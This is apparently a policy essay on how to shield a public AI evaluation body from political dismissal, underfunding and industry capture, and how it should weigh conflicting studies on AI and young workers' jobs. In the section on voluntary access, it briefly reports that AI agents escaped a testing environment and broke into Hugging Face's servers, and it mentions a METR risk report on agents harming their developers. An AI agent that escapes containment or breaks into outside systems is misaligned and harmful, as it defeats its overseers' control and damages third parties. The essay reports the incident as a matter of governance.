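Neither a fixed term nor the bureau's customary independence protected McEntarfer from being fired. She had been in office for about a year and a half. Commissioners normally serve four years, and she was the bureau's only political appointee (Sharma, 2025, *Donald Trump Fires BLS Chief After Weak Jobs Report*). The bureau belongs to the Labor Department but by long practice works without its direction, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*.

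The career staff went on publishing, and their next report was worse, with 22,000 new jobs in August and unemployment at 4.3 per cent, according to Mediaite's *Just 22,000 Jobs in August* (2025). This suggests that a body is safer when many permanent employees produce its figures by a published method, though one report cannot show how staff will behave under years of pressure. An AI evaluation body would also rely on this bureau's data to study employment, so interference at the bureau, which it does not control, could compromise its work. It should run some surveys of its own, partly to check the bureau's data.

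A law can limit an official's dismissal to listed grounds such as misconduct or incapacity, but a government can still look for misconduct or make life unpleasant until the official resigns. In Greece, prosecutors brought a case against the central bank governor's wife, which many people saw as a way to make him resign. Ioannidou and colleagues note that a court eventually found her not guilty.

The statute therefore needs a procedure as well as a list. The accused member should receive written charges and time to answer them, and should stay in post until a court or cross-party committee decides. The US Supreme Court gave this approach some support in June 2026. President Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Court held that his administration had failed to let her argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire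 FTC member but not Fed director*). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that lifting the order protecting her would turn her legal protection into "little more than at-will employment" (quoted by Ballotpedia).

The body also needs to hire, pay and dismiss its own staff. If a ministry lends it staff, they will return to careers that the ministry controls. A minister can evade a rule on hiring through a government-wide recruitment freeze or pay cap, which looks neutral but can leave a small body without its economists or engineers. The statute should exempt the body from both, within its budget. Without analysts, Hungary's council in 2010 could do little with its new veto.

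### The budget

Cukierman and colleagues counted financial independence separately and asked who set a central bank's budget and its senior officials' pay. Central banks earn their own income, but an evaluation body has to get its money from one of three sources, and a government can interfere with all of them.

Most bodies depend on an annual vote for their funding. This is the most democratic arrangement, because elected members decide each year whether the work is worth the cost. But it also lets a majority punish the body for a report by cutting its budget within months, and legislators can say that money is tight rather than defend the cut as retaliation.

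A multi-year settlement fixes the budget for perhaps five years, ideally across an election, but a government can still weaken the body without cutting that budget. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year and the budget stays flat, the body can buy about 14 per cent less after five years, and the loss is probably larger if AI specialists' pay rises faster than prices. Ministers can also give the body new duties without new money. The settlement should therefore rise with wages in the jobs the body recruits for, and any new duty should come with its own funding.

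The third source is a levy on AI companies. A charge of 0.02 per cent on $100 billion of AI sales would raise $20 million, enough for a modest body, and it would not compete with hospitals for tax revenue. But if ministers can change the rate by regulation, they can cut the body's income with less publicity than a budget vote would attract. A levy also makes the body's income depend on the sales of the companies it studies.

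A multi-year settlement voted by parliament is the best of the three funding options. A useful addition would be a rule that parliament cannot cut the body's budget by a larger percentage than it cuts its own in the same year. A later parliament could repeal that rule, but its members would have to vote openly to treat the body worse than themselves.

### An American body after *Trump v. Slaughter*

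In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed the president to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump did not allege any of these, and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the restriction was unconstitutional, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had upheld it.

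The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss the officials who use it so that voters know whom to blame. The Court said the FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, judges cases under them and sues companies. The dissenting justices replied that Congress had been creating agencies with some independence since 1887, and that the Constitution does not mention removal.

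Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but doubted that the old arrangement had ever produced neutral experts. William Humphrey, whose dismissal led to the 1935 case, was a former Republican congressman with close ties to timber companies that had received bad publicity from an FTC investigation. Gorsuch also noted that the agencies overseeing financial markets and elections had no written protection against dismissal, yet had generally operated independently. That independence depended on presidents' restraint, and the ruling gives them less reason to exercise it.

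An AI evaluation body would have none of the powers that the Court called executive, so the majority's main argument applies to it only weakly. The Court left open the status of offices whose powers are "of an investigative and informative nature" and help Congress to legislate. The Federal Reserve kept its protection partly because of its distinct history, which a new AI body would not have. But the Court accepted that Congress may create "independent agencies to assist it with its functions", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. An American body would therefore be safest inside Congress.

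Even there, the protection is not certain. In May 2025 the president dismissed Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress. Her office had released a draft report on training AI with copyrighted works the day before, though the timing does not prove that the report was the reason. The Supreme Court let her stay in her post in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026). That autumn, the administration was still asking an appeals court to let it remove her, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*. An AI body could avoid her office's weakness, which is that it issues regulations and the president appoints the head of the Library.

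The ruling also affects how the body should get company data. The Court regards the discretion to sue on the government's behalf as central to executive power, so if the body could sue an AI company for withholding records, a president would have a better argument for controlling it. The body should instead ask a congressional committee to subpoena the records and enforce the subpoena. Access would then depend on politicians, which is a real drawback, but letting the body sue could put all of it under the president's control.

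If Congress did place the body in the executive branch, its heads would be much easier to remove. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists rules that Congress might still use to limit a president's influence over a commission, such as requiring a minimum number of members to be present or a supermajority for any action. These rules suit a regulator, where the fear is that one party will act alone. In an evaluation body, they would make it easier to suppress reports, because a president could leave seats empty until the board had too few members to approve one. The law should instead require finished reports to be published after 30 days unless four of the five members vote to withhold them.

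Staff may also be less secure. A law professor told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Court mentioned no exception for the civil service rules that protect federal workers from arbitrary dismissal, although earlier rulings still protect them. The Congressional Research Service considers the question open.

### A majority can still abolish the body

A parliament that can pass a law can also repeal it, as New Zealand's did in 2024, and even Hungary's constitution did not protect its council from a party with two thirds of the seats. Cukierman and colleagues begin their article with a children's story by Arnold Lobel that illustrates the problem. Frog wants to stop eating cookies, so he ties them up in a box and puts it on a high shelf, but Toad points out that they can climb the ladder.

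A designer can still make the body harder to close. The strongest incentive for parties to keep it is that each expects to be in opposition one day. If opposition parties can appoint some members and request studies, closing the body takes those powers away from the current opposition, and from the governing party if it loses the next election. A bipartisan vote at the start is not enough to protect the body, as the closure of New Zealand's commission showed.

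Giving members very secure positions can make a government more tempted to abolish the body, as Michael Reddell argued about New Zealand's commission. This is a reason not to extend terms to 18 years. A new government that will fill 40 per cent of the seats by the next election has something to gain by waiting instead of abolishing the body.

Regular outside users also help protect the body. A law could give it a fixed place in lawmaking, like that of the US Congressional Budget Office, by requiring every major bill on AI to carry a short note from it. Unions, employers and local councils would also notice if an annual survey they used in pay talks or planning were closed, but they would be less likely to miss occasional reports, however good.

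Scheduled reviews give critics a way to raise complaints without proposing a repeal bill. The law could require parliament to debate the latest five-yearly outside review before any bill to close the body proceeds. A majority could remove that clause first, but this would take time and attract attention. Unlike the review in Banks's proposal for a renewable mandate, this one should not determine whether the body continues.

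Some of an evaluation body's work can survive its closure. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six arrangements for governing AI and suggests that good design matters more for an institution's ability to withstand shocks than for its legitimacy. Rost was the only rater and offers the ratings as hypotheses. Oversight of the software that US courts use in sentencing rated fairly well for withstanding shocks because many states and courts make their own decisions, though nobody monitors the software nationally. An evaluation body could get part of that benefit by depositing its methods, survey data and unpublished drafts with several universities, under an agreement that lets them publish if it closes. Companies' confidential records would have to stay out of the deposit, but a government that closed the body to stop a report would be less likely to succeed.

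## Protecting the body from the AI industry and other interests

Even if ministers cannot dismiss or underfund a body, it can still end up serving outside interests, as Australia's Tariff Board served manufacturers. AI companies are richer than those manufacturers were and hold more of the evidence. They can influence an advisory body in several ways, and a rule against one may not prevent the others.

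### How influence reaches an adviser

Suppose a company's hiring software wrongly rejects two million older applicants, who lose $50 each, or $100 million in total, while the company would lose $40 million in sales if people found out. Few applicants would spend a day writing to a public inquiry over $50, but the company would spend a few million dollars to influence it. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 that members of a large group benefit from a campaign whether or not they help to pay for it, so most leave the work to others, while a few companies with a lot to lose organise easily. In 1971 George Stigler used similar reasoning to argue that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

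*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, argues that this tendency is stronger where technology changes fast, companies know more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. The sums in AI are large. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

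Companies can also profit from what officials do not know. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled this in 1991 with a government, an agency and a firm. The firm knows its own costs, and the agency sometimes discovers them. If the agency reports them, the government pays the firm less. If the agency claims to have found nothing, the firm keeps the difference, so it will pay the agency up to that amount to stay silent. In the model the agency can hide evidence but cannot forge it. The government can respond by rewarding the agency for disclosure or by reducing what the firm gains from silence. Laffont and Tirole concluded that an interest group has more power when it benefits from the government's ignorance.

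The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described the opposite tactic, information capture, in which companies submit so much technical material that officials cannot work through it and other groups stop trying to keep up. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. They found little support for the idea that comments alone overwhelm officials. Comments from universities, government bodies, trade associations and civil society groups contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. But the study excluded reports attached to the comments, where a flood of material would probably be, and did not cover what companies sent to officials privately.

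An industry can influence regulators without payment or threats if they come to share its outlook. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) argues that US financial regulators came to believe that deregulation served the public. Regulators tend to adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group or as having high status. This influence is harder to prove or prevent than bribery because nobody has to offer anything, as ProMarket notes in its summary of the argument. The same could easily happen in AI, where evaluators and company engineers have often trained together and go to the same conferences.

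The hope of a later industry job can also influence officials. Carpenter and Moss describe a US telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in several industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, became a vice president at a regulated company. A company can create this hope without making an offer, because officials see which of their colleagues it hires.

### Agreement with industry is not proof

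The telecommunications case makes capture plausible, but Carpenter and Moss warn that this is far from proof. They compare it to a murder in which witnesses had heard the victim arguing with his son. The police should investigate the son, but nobody should convict him on that evidence.

In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the railroads' regulator. He predicted that the regulator would increasingly take the railroads' view as it got older. Scholars and senators have quoted the letter as evidence of regulatory capture ever since, but it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected.

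To meet Carpenter and Moss's test, a critic needs evidence of a repeated shift that the industry deliberately caused. An evaluation body can make it possible to apply this test by recording every change between a draft and a final report, who asked for it and what evidence they gave. Suppose a draft finds that AI cut junior jobs in accounting by 8 per cent, and the final report says 3 per cent after a company objected. If the company showed that some firms had only renamed those jobs, the change was a correction. If the record contains no new evidence, the critic has a much stronger case, especially if the same thing happened in other reports.

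Companies rarely point out errors that flatter them, so even honest corrections made after their comments will tend to favour them. A pattern of changes in companies' favour therefore needs careful interpretation. The body should have its own reviewers look for errors that flatter companies.

People can also influence policy by accusing a regulator of capture. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the term for companies that try to prevent regulation by claiming the regulator would be captured. People who dislike an evaluation body's findings will make similar claims about it, which is another reason to keep the record of changes.

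### When suppressing a finding pays

A company that cares only about money will try to suppress a finding when

value of suppressing it × chance of success > cost of trying

In the hiring software example, where all the numbers are still invented, suppressing the finding is worth $40 million to the company. It could spend $5 million on consultants, lawyers and hospitality for a 30 per cent chance of success. The expected gain is $12 million, which is more than the attempt costs.

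If the body published its drafts along with every company comment, staff would have to explain in public why a finding had disappeared. If that cut the company's chance of getting the finding removed to 10 per cent, its expected gain would fall to $4 million. Alternatively, a university and a union might have their own data. If there were a 60 per cent chance that one of them would publish the same finding anyway, suppression would protect, on average, only 40 per cent of the $40 million.

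| Invented case | Value of suppression | Chance of success | Expected gain | Does spending $5 million pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | $40 million | 30% | $12 million | Yes |
| Published drafts and comments | $40 million | 10% | $4 million | No |
| Rival data sources | $16 million | 30% | $4.8 million | Only just not |
| Both protections | $16 million | 10% | $1.6 million | No |
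| Both, with 50 times as much at stake | $800 million | 10% | $80 million | Yes |

The last row is worrying because some findings about AI could affect billions of dollars of sales. To make the attempt unprofitable in that case, the body would have to cut the chance of success to about 0.6 per cent or make the attempt far more expensive. Criminal penalties would raise the cost, and a rule that no single official can withhold a report would lower the chance of success.

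The calculation also depends on the rival sources being independent. If three universities all use a data set supplied by the same company, they count as one source at most. Publishing drafts does not help when a company persuades the body never to ask a question, because there is no draft to publish.

### What researchers have found about AI policy

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) studied capture in US AI policy through 17 expert interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, held in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and most were in the United States. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. They showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

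| Route | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 | Example from the interviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling legislators that rules would help China win a race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding laboratories and supplying computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Politicians deferring to famous executives |
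| Influence on the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

Only one interviewee discussed information overload, which fits what Tran and colleagues found in public comments. Most interviewees feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all, whereas Stigler's followers worried more about large firms using strict rules to keep out new rivals. Only three interviewees discussed companies using policy to affect competition.

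The counts show how many experts thought a route important, not how often companies use it or whether it works. The sample was small and not random, and showing interviewees a table may have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues also warn against concluding that companies have already captured AI policy, and most of their interviewees did not think they had.

More recent evidence shows attempts at influence more clearly than it shows results. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases of them in 100 news articles about the EU's AI law and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. The most common included claims that regulation stifles innovation, and disputed or unlawful readings of copyright, privacy, labour and competition law. But news coverage of four big events is a poor guide to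 ordinary lobbying. A company that argues publicly that rules will slow innovation may also be right, and Carpenter and Moss's standard would require much more than such arguments to establish capture.

A 2026 draft bill is a more specific example of agenda-setting. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic floated the draft to Congress. Under it, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as a biological weapon, cyberattack or loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A high threshold is defensible in a law that lets a government block a model, but an evaluation body that used this one to decide what to study would ignore most of what AI does to workers, patients and pupils.

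### Voluntary access and the OpenAI dismissals

In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR (2026) test internal models and review unpublished evidence for a report on the risk that AI agents would harm their own developers. The companies could decide which of that evidence METR published but had no editorial control over the report. In its *June 2026 progress report*, METR wrote that the deeper access had allowed it to state a limit on the risk without the caveats of earlier projects. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI went further and promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees.

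These arrangements can produce good work, but they last only as long as the companies want them. A dispute at OpenAI illustrates this. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

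OpenAI and the researchers give different reasons for the firings, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he believed the company had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their joint letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI gave no further details, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

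OpenAI invited METR in, wrote the rules on what its staff could tell METR, investigated whether staff had broken those rules, and decided the punishment. This matters for the design of a public body even if OpenAI applied sensible rules correctly, because employees elsewhere now have a reason to tell evaluators less.

The same problem affects research on jobs. In 2025 an economic researcher named Cunningham left OpenAI and accused it of silencing research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. OpenAI denied this and said it had expanded its economic research. A company may have good reasons not to publish a study, but a public body should not have to wait for the company to decide to publish it.

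### Access by right, with limits

A power to demand access would let the body set the terms of that access. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that evaluators write down their question, methods and data needs before they start, and that an impartial arbitrator settle any dispute with the company. They base part of this on the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires researchers who want data from large online platforms to show that the request is necessary and proportionate, and lets platforms propose other data that would answer the same question.

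The body would need to protect the records it receives. It could examine them in a secure facility from which nobody can copy files, publish results only in aggregate, and punish staff who leak. The OBR's accidental release of its own forecast shows why the body should also pay for outside security checks. A company should be able to object that a passage reveals a trade secret, but an arbitrator should decide. If a company refuses to supply records, the body should state in its report what is missing, so that readers do not take the lack of evidence as a good sign.

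The law should also protect employees who answer the body's questions, as Australia's Productivity Commission Act does for the Commission's witnesses. The protection should cover only disclosures made to the body through a secure channel. If it also covered disclosures to journalists or rival companies, an employee could sell secrets and claim to have been helping an inquiry.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) offers some guidance on when the body should do this work itself, based on a comparison of nine US auditing systems in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where information was sensitive, companies' claims were costly to check, risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. The study did not measure which systems worked best. Still, it makes sense for the body's own staff to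 handle confidential usage records, while outside laboratories run tests that need only a public version of the model.

An access power creates problems besides security risks. Companies will challenge requests in court, and may answer broad ones with millions of records, the kind of flood Wagner describes. The body also cannot obtain records that nobody keeps. Kalkar and colleagues note that organisations often do not collect information about what happens after they adopt an AI system. A hospital, for example, may know how many scans its software read but not how often doctors overruled it. The law could require some users of AI to keep such records, but small organisations would find this expensive.

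### Separating the payer from the evaluator

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities the banks sold. A bank that did not get a top rating from one agency could go to another. This gave the agencies a reason to be generous, and they gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages. Kalkar and colleagues see the same danger in AI, where developers usually choose and pay the outsiders who test their models.

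With a pooled fund, companies pay a compulsory fee whatever the result of the evaluation, and a separate administrator chooses and pays the laboratory. The US board that oversees company auditors has used compulsory fees since a 2002 law, and the financial regulator approves its budget. The US government and vehicle makers jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution and uses separate committees to oversee research and review the results.

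Voluntary industry funding gives a body weaker protection than compulsory funding. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what the company removes from its platforms. The trust protects the money Meta has already paid, but the board depends on Meta to add more.

An evaluation body should use pooled industry fees only to buy model tests, and parliament should fund its core budget. Companies that pay regularly tend to gain influence even when they don't choose the evaluator. US drug companies, for example, pay fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews, and the agency negotiates its performance targets with them when the fees come up for renewal.

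Payments in kind need the same treatment. METR relies on donations and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy, but it has accepted free access and computing credits from companies whose models it assesses. A public body could pay the normal price for both.

### Conflicts, careers and the risk of ignorance

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that five of the 17 researchers who wrote a paper calling for evidence-based AI policy had commercial ties that the paper did not disclose. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. A legislator reading the paper would have wanted to know about these ties, even though they do not make it wrong.

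Staff and panel members should publish their financial interests, employers and research funders for the past five years. Anyone who owns shares in a company, or whose close family does, should take no part in evaluating it. Kalkar and colleagues would also bar evaluators from selling advice to the companies they examine. US law already bars financial auditors from selling some services to the companies they audit.

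Cooling-off rules, which bar officials from joining certain companies for a time after they leave, are harder to get right. If a company would pay an analyst $500,000 a year, a one-year ban costs the analyst most of that, which may deter good candidates from applying. For staff, the ban should therefore cover only companies whose products they have evaluated, and the body should pay their salaries while it lasts. Board members should face a longer ban that covers more companies, because they decide what the body publishes.

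Better pay would make leaving less attractive, but the body can't match industry salaries for everyone. To use invented figures, raising the pay of 15 technical specialists from $150,000 to $400,000 would cost $3.75 million a year, almost a fifth of a $20 million budget, and that money would otherwise pay for surveys. It would be better to pay a few specialists well and hire others for single studies.

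A body that applied all these rules strictly might know very little about AI. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' staff and contractors. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable. One of their interviewees recalled a congressional hearing where former officials working for a cryptocurrency company mixed expertise with points that suited their employer. Without engineers' help, an economist might measure a product that nobody uses any more or misread a company's logs.

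There is a good case for involving industry staff in the body's work, but not for letting them control its findings. Engineers from AI companies should help to define the question, explain the data and check drafts for factual errors, with their comments published. They should not vote on conclusions or stay on a company's payroll while working for the body. The body should also recruit people who have left the industry, subject to the rules on shareholdings, because they know which questions a company would prefer to avoid.

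Disclosure rules do little to stop the body from adopting the industry's outlook, since a person with no shares in AI companies may still admire the people who run them. The best protection is to include people from different professions, so that a labour lawyer or a nurse can question an engineer's assumption that the team has treated as obvious.

### Workers, consumers and open data

Individuals rarely have the time or data to answer a technical consultation. Tran and colleagues set aside 10,452 comments as too short to analyse, about 80 per cent of them from individuals. An evaluation body could give grants to unions, patient groups and consumer organisations so that they can hire a statistician or survey their members. The grants would make it easier for large groups to take part when each member has only a small stake, a difficulty Olson described.

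Grants also create a risk, because the body would be paying groups that might later praise it. A separate panel should award the grants before the body has reached a view, and applicants should have to publish whatever they find. Because participation takes time, the body should reserve these grants for its year-long inquiries.

Open data lets others check a finding and makes suppression less useful, as in the calculation above. The body should publish its survey data with names and identifying details removed, though this won't always be enough, since people could still recognise the only radiologist in a small town. Company records would have to stay closed, but the body could let approved outside researchers use them in its secure facility. Several sources of data are worth the extra cost if they are separate from one another. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which proposes that licensed private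 firms should regulate AI, describes this as an advantage of having several overseers, but warns that the overseers might collude with the companies.

### Pressure from everyone else

Interests other than AI companies will also try to shape the body's findings. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens established groups in education, health care, law, finance and the media. A doctors' association might press the body to judge diagnostic software against the best specialist, even when the patient's alternative is a six-month wait.

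Unions have a similar interest in reports that count the jobs lost and leave out the jobs created. Rights holders can campaign until a minister closes a question, as they did over copyright in Australia. A large AI company may also want the body to treat that company's safety practices as the standard, so that smaller rivals look careless. The rules on disclosure, published comments and separate funding should apply to all these groups.

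Advocacy groups need the same scrutiny. In Tran and colleagues' data, 13 of the 38 commenters that cited their own work most often were civil society organisations and 10 were businesses. Citing your own research is often reasonable, but a set of submissions from a cause's supporters may contain less independent evidence than it seems to. Professional evaluators also have an interest. Kalkar and colleagues, who want wider and compulsory verification of AI systems, work for organisations in the evaluation field and could gain from the demand this would create.

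Security agencies are the hardest case, because they can refuse to show their evidence and can ask the body to keep its own evidence secret. Sometimes secrecy is justified, as with a study that explains how to use a model to attack a power grid. But an agency that uses the AI system being evaluated may also want to hide the system's faults. The body should have a few staff with security clearance. When it withholds part of a study, it should say so and still publish the conclusion. A cross-party committee with clearance should read the full version and decide, by a set date, whether the secrecy is still justified.

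## Reaching a finding when the evidence conflicts

An evaluation body that no minister or company controls still has to decide what to publish when good researchers disagree, as they do about AI and young people's jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, report that Americans aged 22 to 25 have lost ground in the occupations most exposed to AI, those whose tasks a language model could most easily do or speed up. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, found fewer young people starting permanent jobs in exposed occupations, but no significant difference in total employment between heavy users of AI and other firms. In November Statistics Canada found little sign that AI was behind a fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

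A body that chose its method after seeing these results could justify almost any answer, so it should publish a procedure beforehand:

1. Fix the question and the outcome measure.
2. Gather all the studies.
3. Find out why they differ.
4. Pay researchers who disagree to run a test together.
5. State confidence on a fixed scale.
6. Publish dissent.
7. Name the evidence that would change the finding.
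8. Set a date for reviewing it.

### Fixing the question

Ministers will ask whether AI is taking young people's jobs. Medical reviewers turn vague questions like this into precise ones by naming the population, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome. The body can do the same by asking how the use of generative AI changed the number of people aged 22 to 25 in work between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with the number there would have been without it. It can also list other outcomes, such as hires, hours and pay, if it does so before seeing any results.

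The Stanford study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues shows the risk of changing the measure later. Earlier versions led with an estimate that allowed for shocks to individual firms, which gave a relative decline of 13 per cent in the data to July 2025 and 16 per cent in the data to September 2025. The August 2026 version leads with a simpler comparison, which gives 19 per cent. The simpler comparison gives 15 per cent for the data to July 2025, so of the six-point rise in the headline figure since then, four points reflect a wider gap and two come from the change of measure.

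Brynjolfsson and colleagues disclose the change and have a sensible reason for it, since the simple comparison needs no modelling choices. They also report that the firm-level estimates moved more than the simple ones when they improved their data. But a public body that had equally good reasons for switching to a measure that gave a larger number would spend months defending itself.

### Gathering the studies

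The American data come from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared the two most exposed groups with the other three. Young people's employment fell by about 11 per cent in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. Workers over 30 showed no comparable gap.

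Bergeaud and colleagues used French administrative records of people starting and leaving permanent jobs between January 2019 and March 2026, along with a Banque de France survey of firms' use of AI. A language model rated how well AI could do the tasks in each occupation. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 per cent in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed between November 2022 and March 2026. Departures from permanent jobs in this age group fell by 23 and 6 per cent respectively.

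Statistics Canada's November study also looked at hiring, and Head Topics reported that youth hiring had fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI as well, which suggests that something other than AI caused at least some of the decline. An earlier paper from the agency, *Tendances de l'emploi au Canada à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2026), found that employment rose at every level of exposure between November 2022 and December 2025, though growth was weaker among younger workers.

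A body that relied only on these three studies would be cherry-picking its evidence. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of exposed young workers in the US and the UK. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) describes a Swedish study that attributes the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy, but also finds that young people are losing out in exposed fields. The OECD's *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026) notes that young people's prospects had begun to worsen before large language models took off. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French finance ministry's DG Trésor, concludes that empirical studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment.

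Counting the studies on each side would be a mistake. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes an approach many researchers use, which combines employment data with a score for each occupation's exposure to AI. If ten teams use the same score and it wrongly rates nursing as exposed, all ten will make the same error. The body also needs to ask for unpublished work, because journals and newspapers are less interested in studies that find no effect.

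### Why a 19 per cent gap does not settle total job losses

The 19 per cent is a comparison between two groups of jobs. Suppose there are 100 exposed jobs and 100 others. If the exposed jobs fall to 81 and the others stay at 100, the exposed group is 19 per cent behind and 19 jobs have gone. If the exposed jobs fall to 90 and the others rise to 111, the gap is again 19 per cent, because 90 is about 81 per cent of 111, but the total has risen from 200 jobs to 201.

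The real American figures lie between these cases. Exposed occupations accounted for about 57 per cent of the age group's jobs in November 2022, so the third row of the table starts with 57 exposed jobs and 43 others.

| Case | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Gap | Change in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented, others flat | 100 to 81 | 100 to 100 | 19% | −19 in 200 |
| Invented, others growing | 100 to 90 | 100 to 111 | 19% | +1 in 200 |
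| American data, ages 22–25 | 57 to 51 | 43 to 47 | 19% | −2 in 100 |

The number of people aged 22 to 25 working at these firms fell by 1.9 per cent, so reading 19 per cent as the share of young people's jobs that AI had destroyed would overstate the loss tenfold.

Even the 1.9 per cent is not an estimate of AI's effect, because nobody knows how employment in this age group would have changed without AI. The less exposed jobs are not a clean comparison either, because displaced workers may move into them. If five people who would have become junior accountants take jobs in care homes instead, exposed jobs fall from 100 to 95 and the others rise from 100 to 105. The gap is then almost 10 per cent, although nobody is out of work. Those five people may earn less, which is a reason to measure pay as well.

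The French hiring figures are also easy to misread as job losses. *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes* (Rahmoune, 2026), an article on the technology site Clubic, ran under a headline saying that AI had destroyed 75,000 permanent contracts a year. But the 75,000 is the yearly fall in new permanent hires in the most exposed occupations. Suppose those occupations employ 100 young people, with 20 arriving and 20 leaving each year. If arrivals fall by 28 per cent and departures by 23 per cent, about 14.4 arrive and 15.4 leave, so the number employed falls by about one. Job hunters still have a grievance, since there are almost six fewer openings.

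### Finding out why the studies differ

Part of the apparent conflict goes away once the body compares what each team measured. Bergeaud and colleagues counted people starting and leaving jobs, while the 19 per cent refers to people in jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the American gap comes from reduced hiring, with no sign that exposed young workers are leaving or losing their jobs more often. The two studies agree on that point.

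The sample also matters, because ADP's clients in the study are larger than the average American firm and more of their staff work in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large official household survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind employment in the least exposed fifth by 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data, but by only 2.2 points in the survey. The survey estimate's margin of error included zero.

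Most of the disagreement between the payroll data and the survey came from education, health and public administration, where the Census Bureau had revised the weights it uses to scale up the survey. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. So the payroll data probably represent office industries fairly well but the whole economy poorly.

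Education is the hardest difference to resolve. Before adjustment, the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed by 18 points. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimate halved to 9 points. The smaller figure is better if something unrelated to AI hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI replaces the knowledge that universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect, and the larger figure is better. The data don't show which explanation is right, so the body should publish both estimates.

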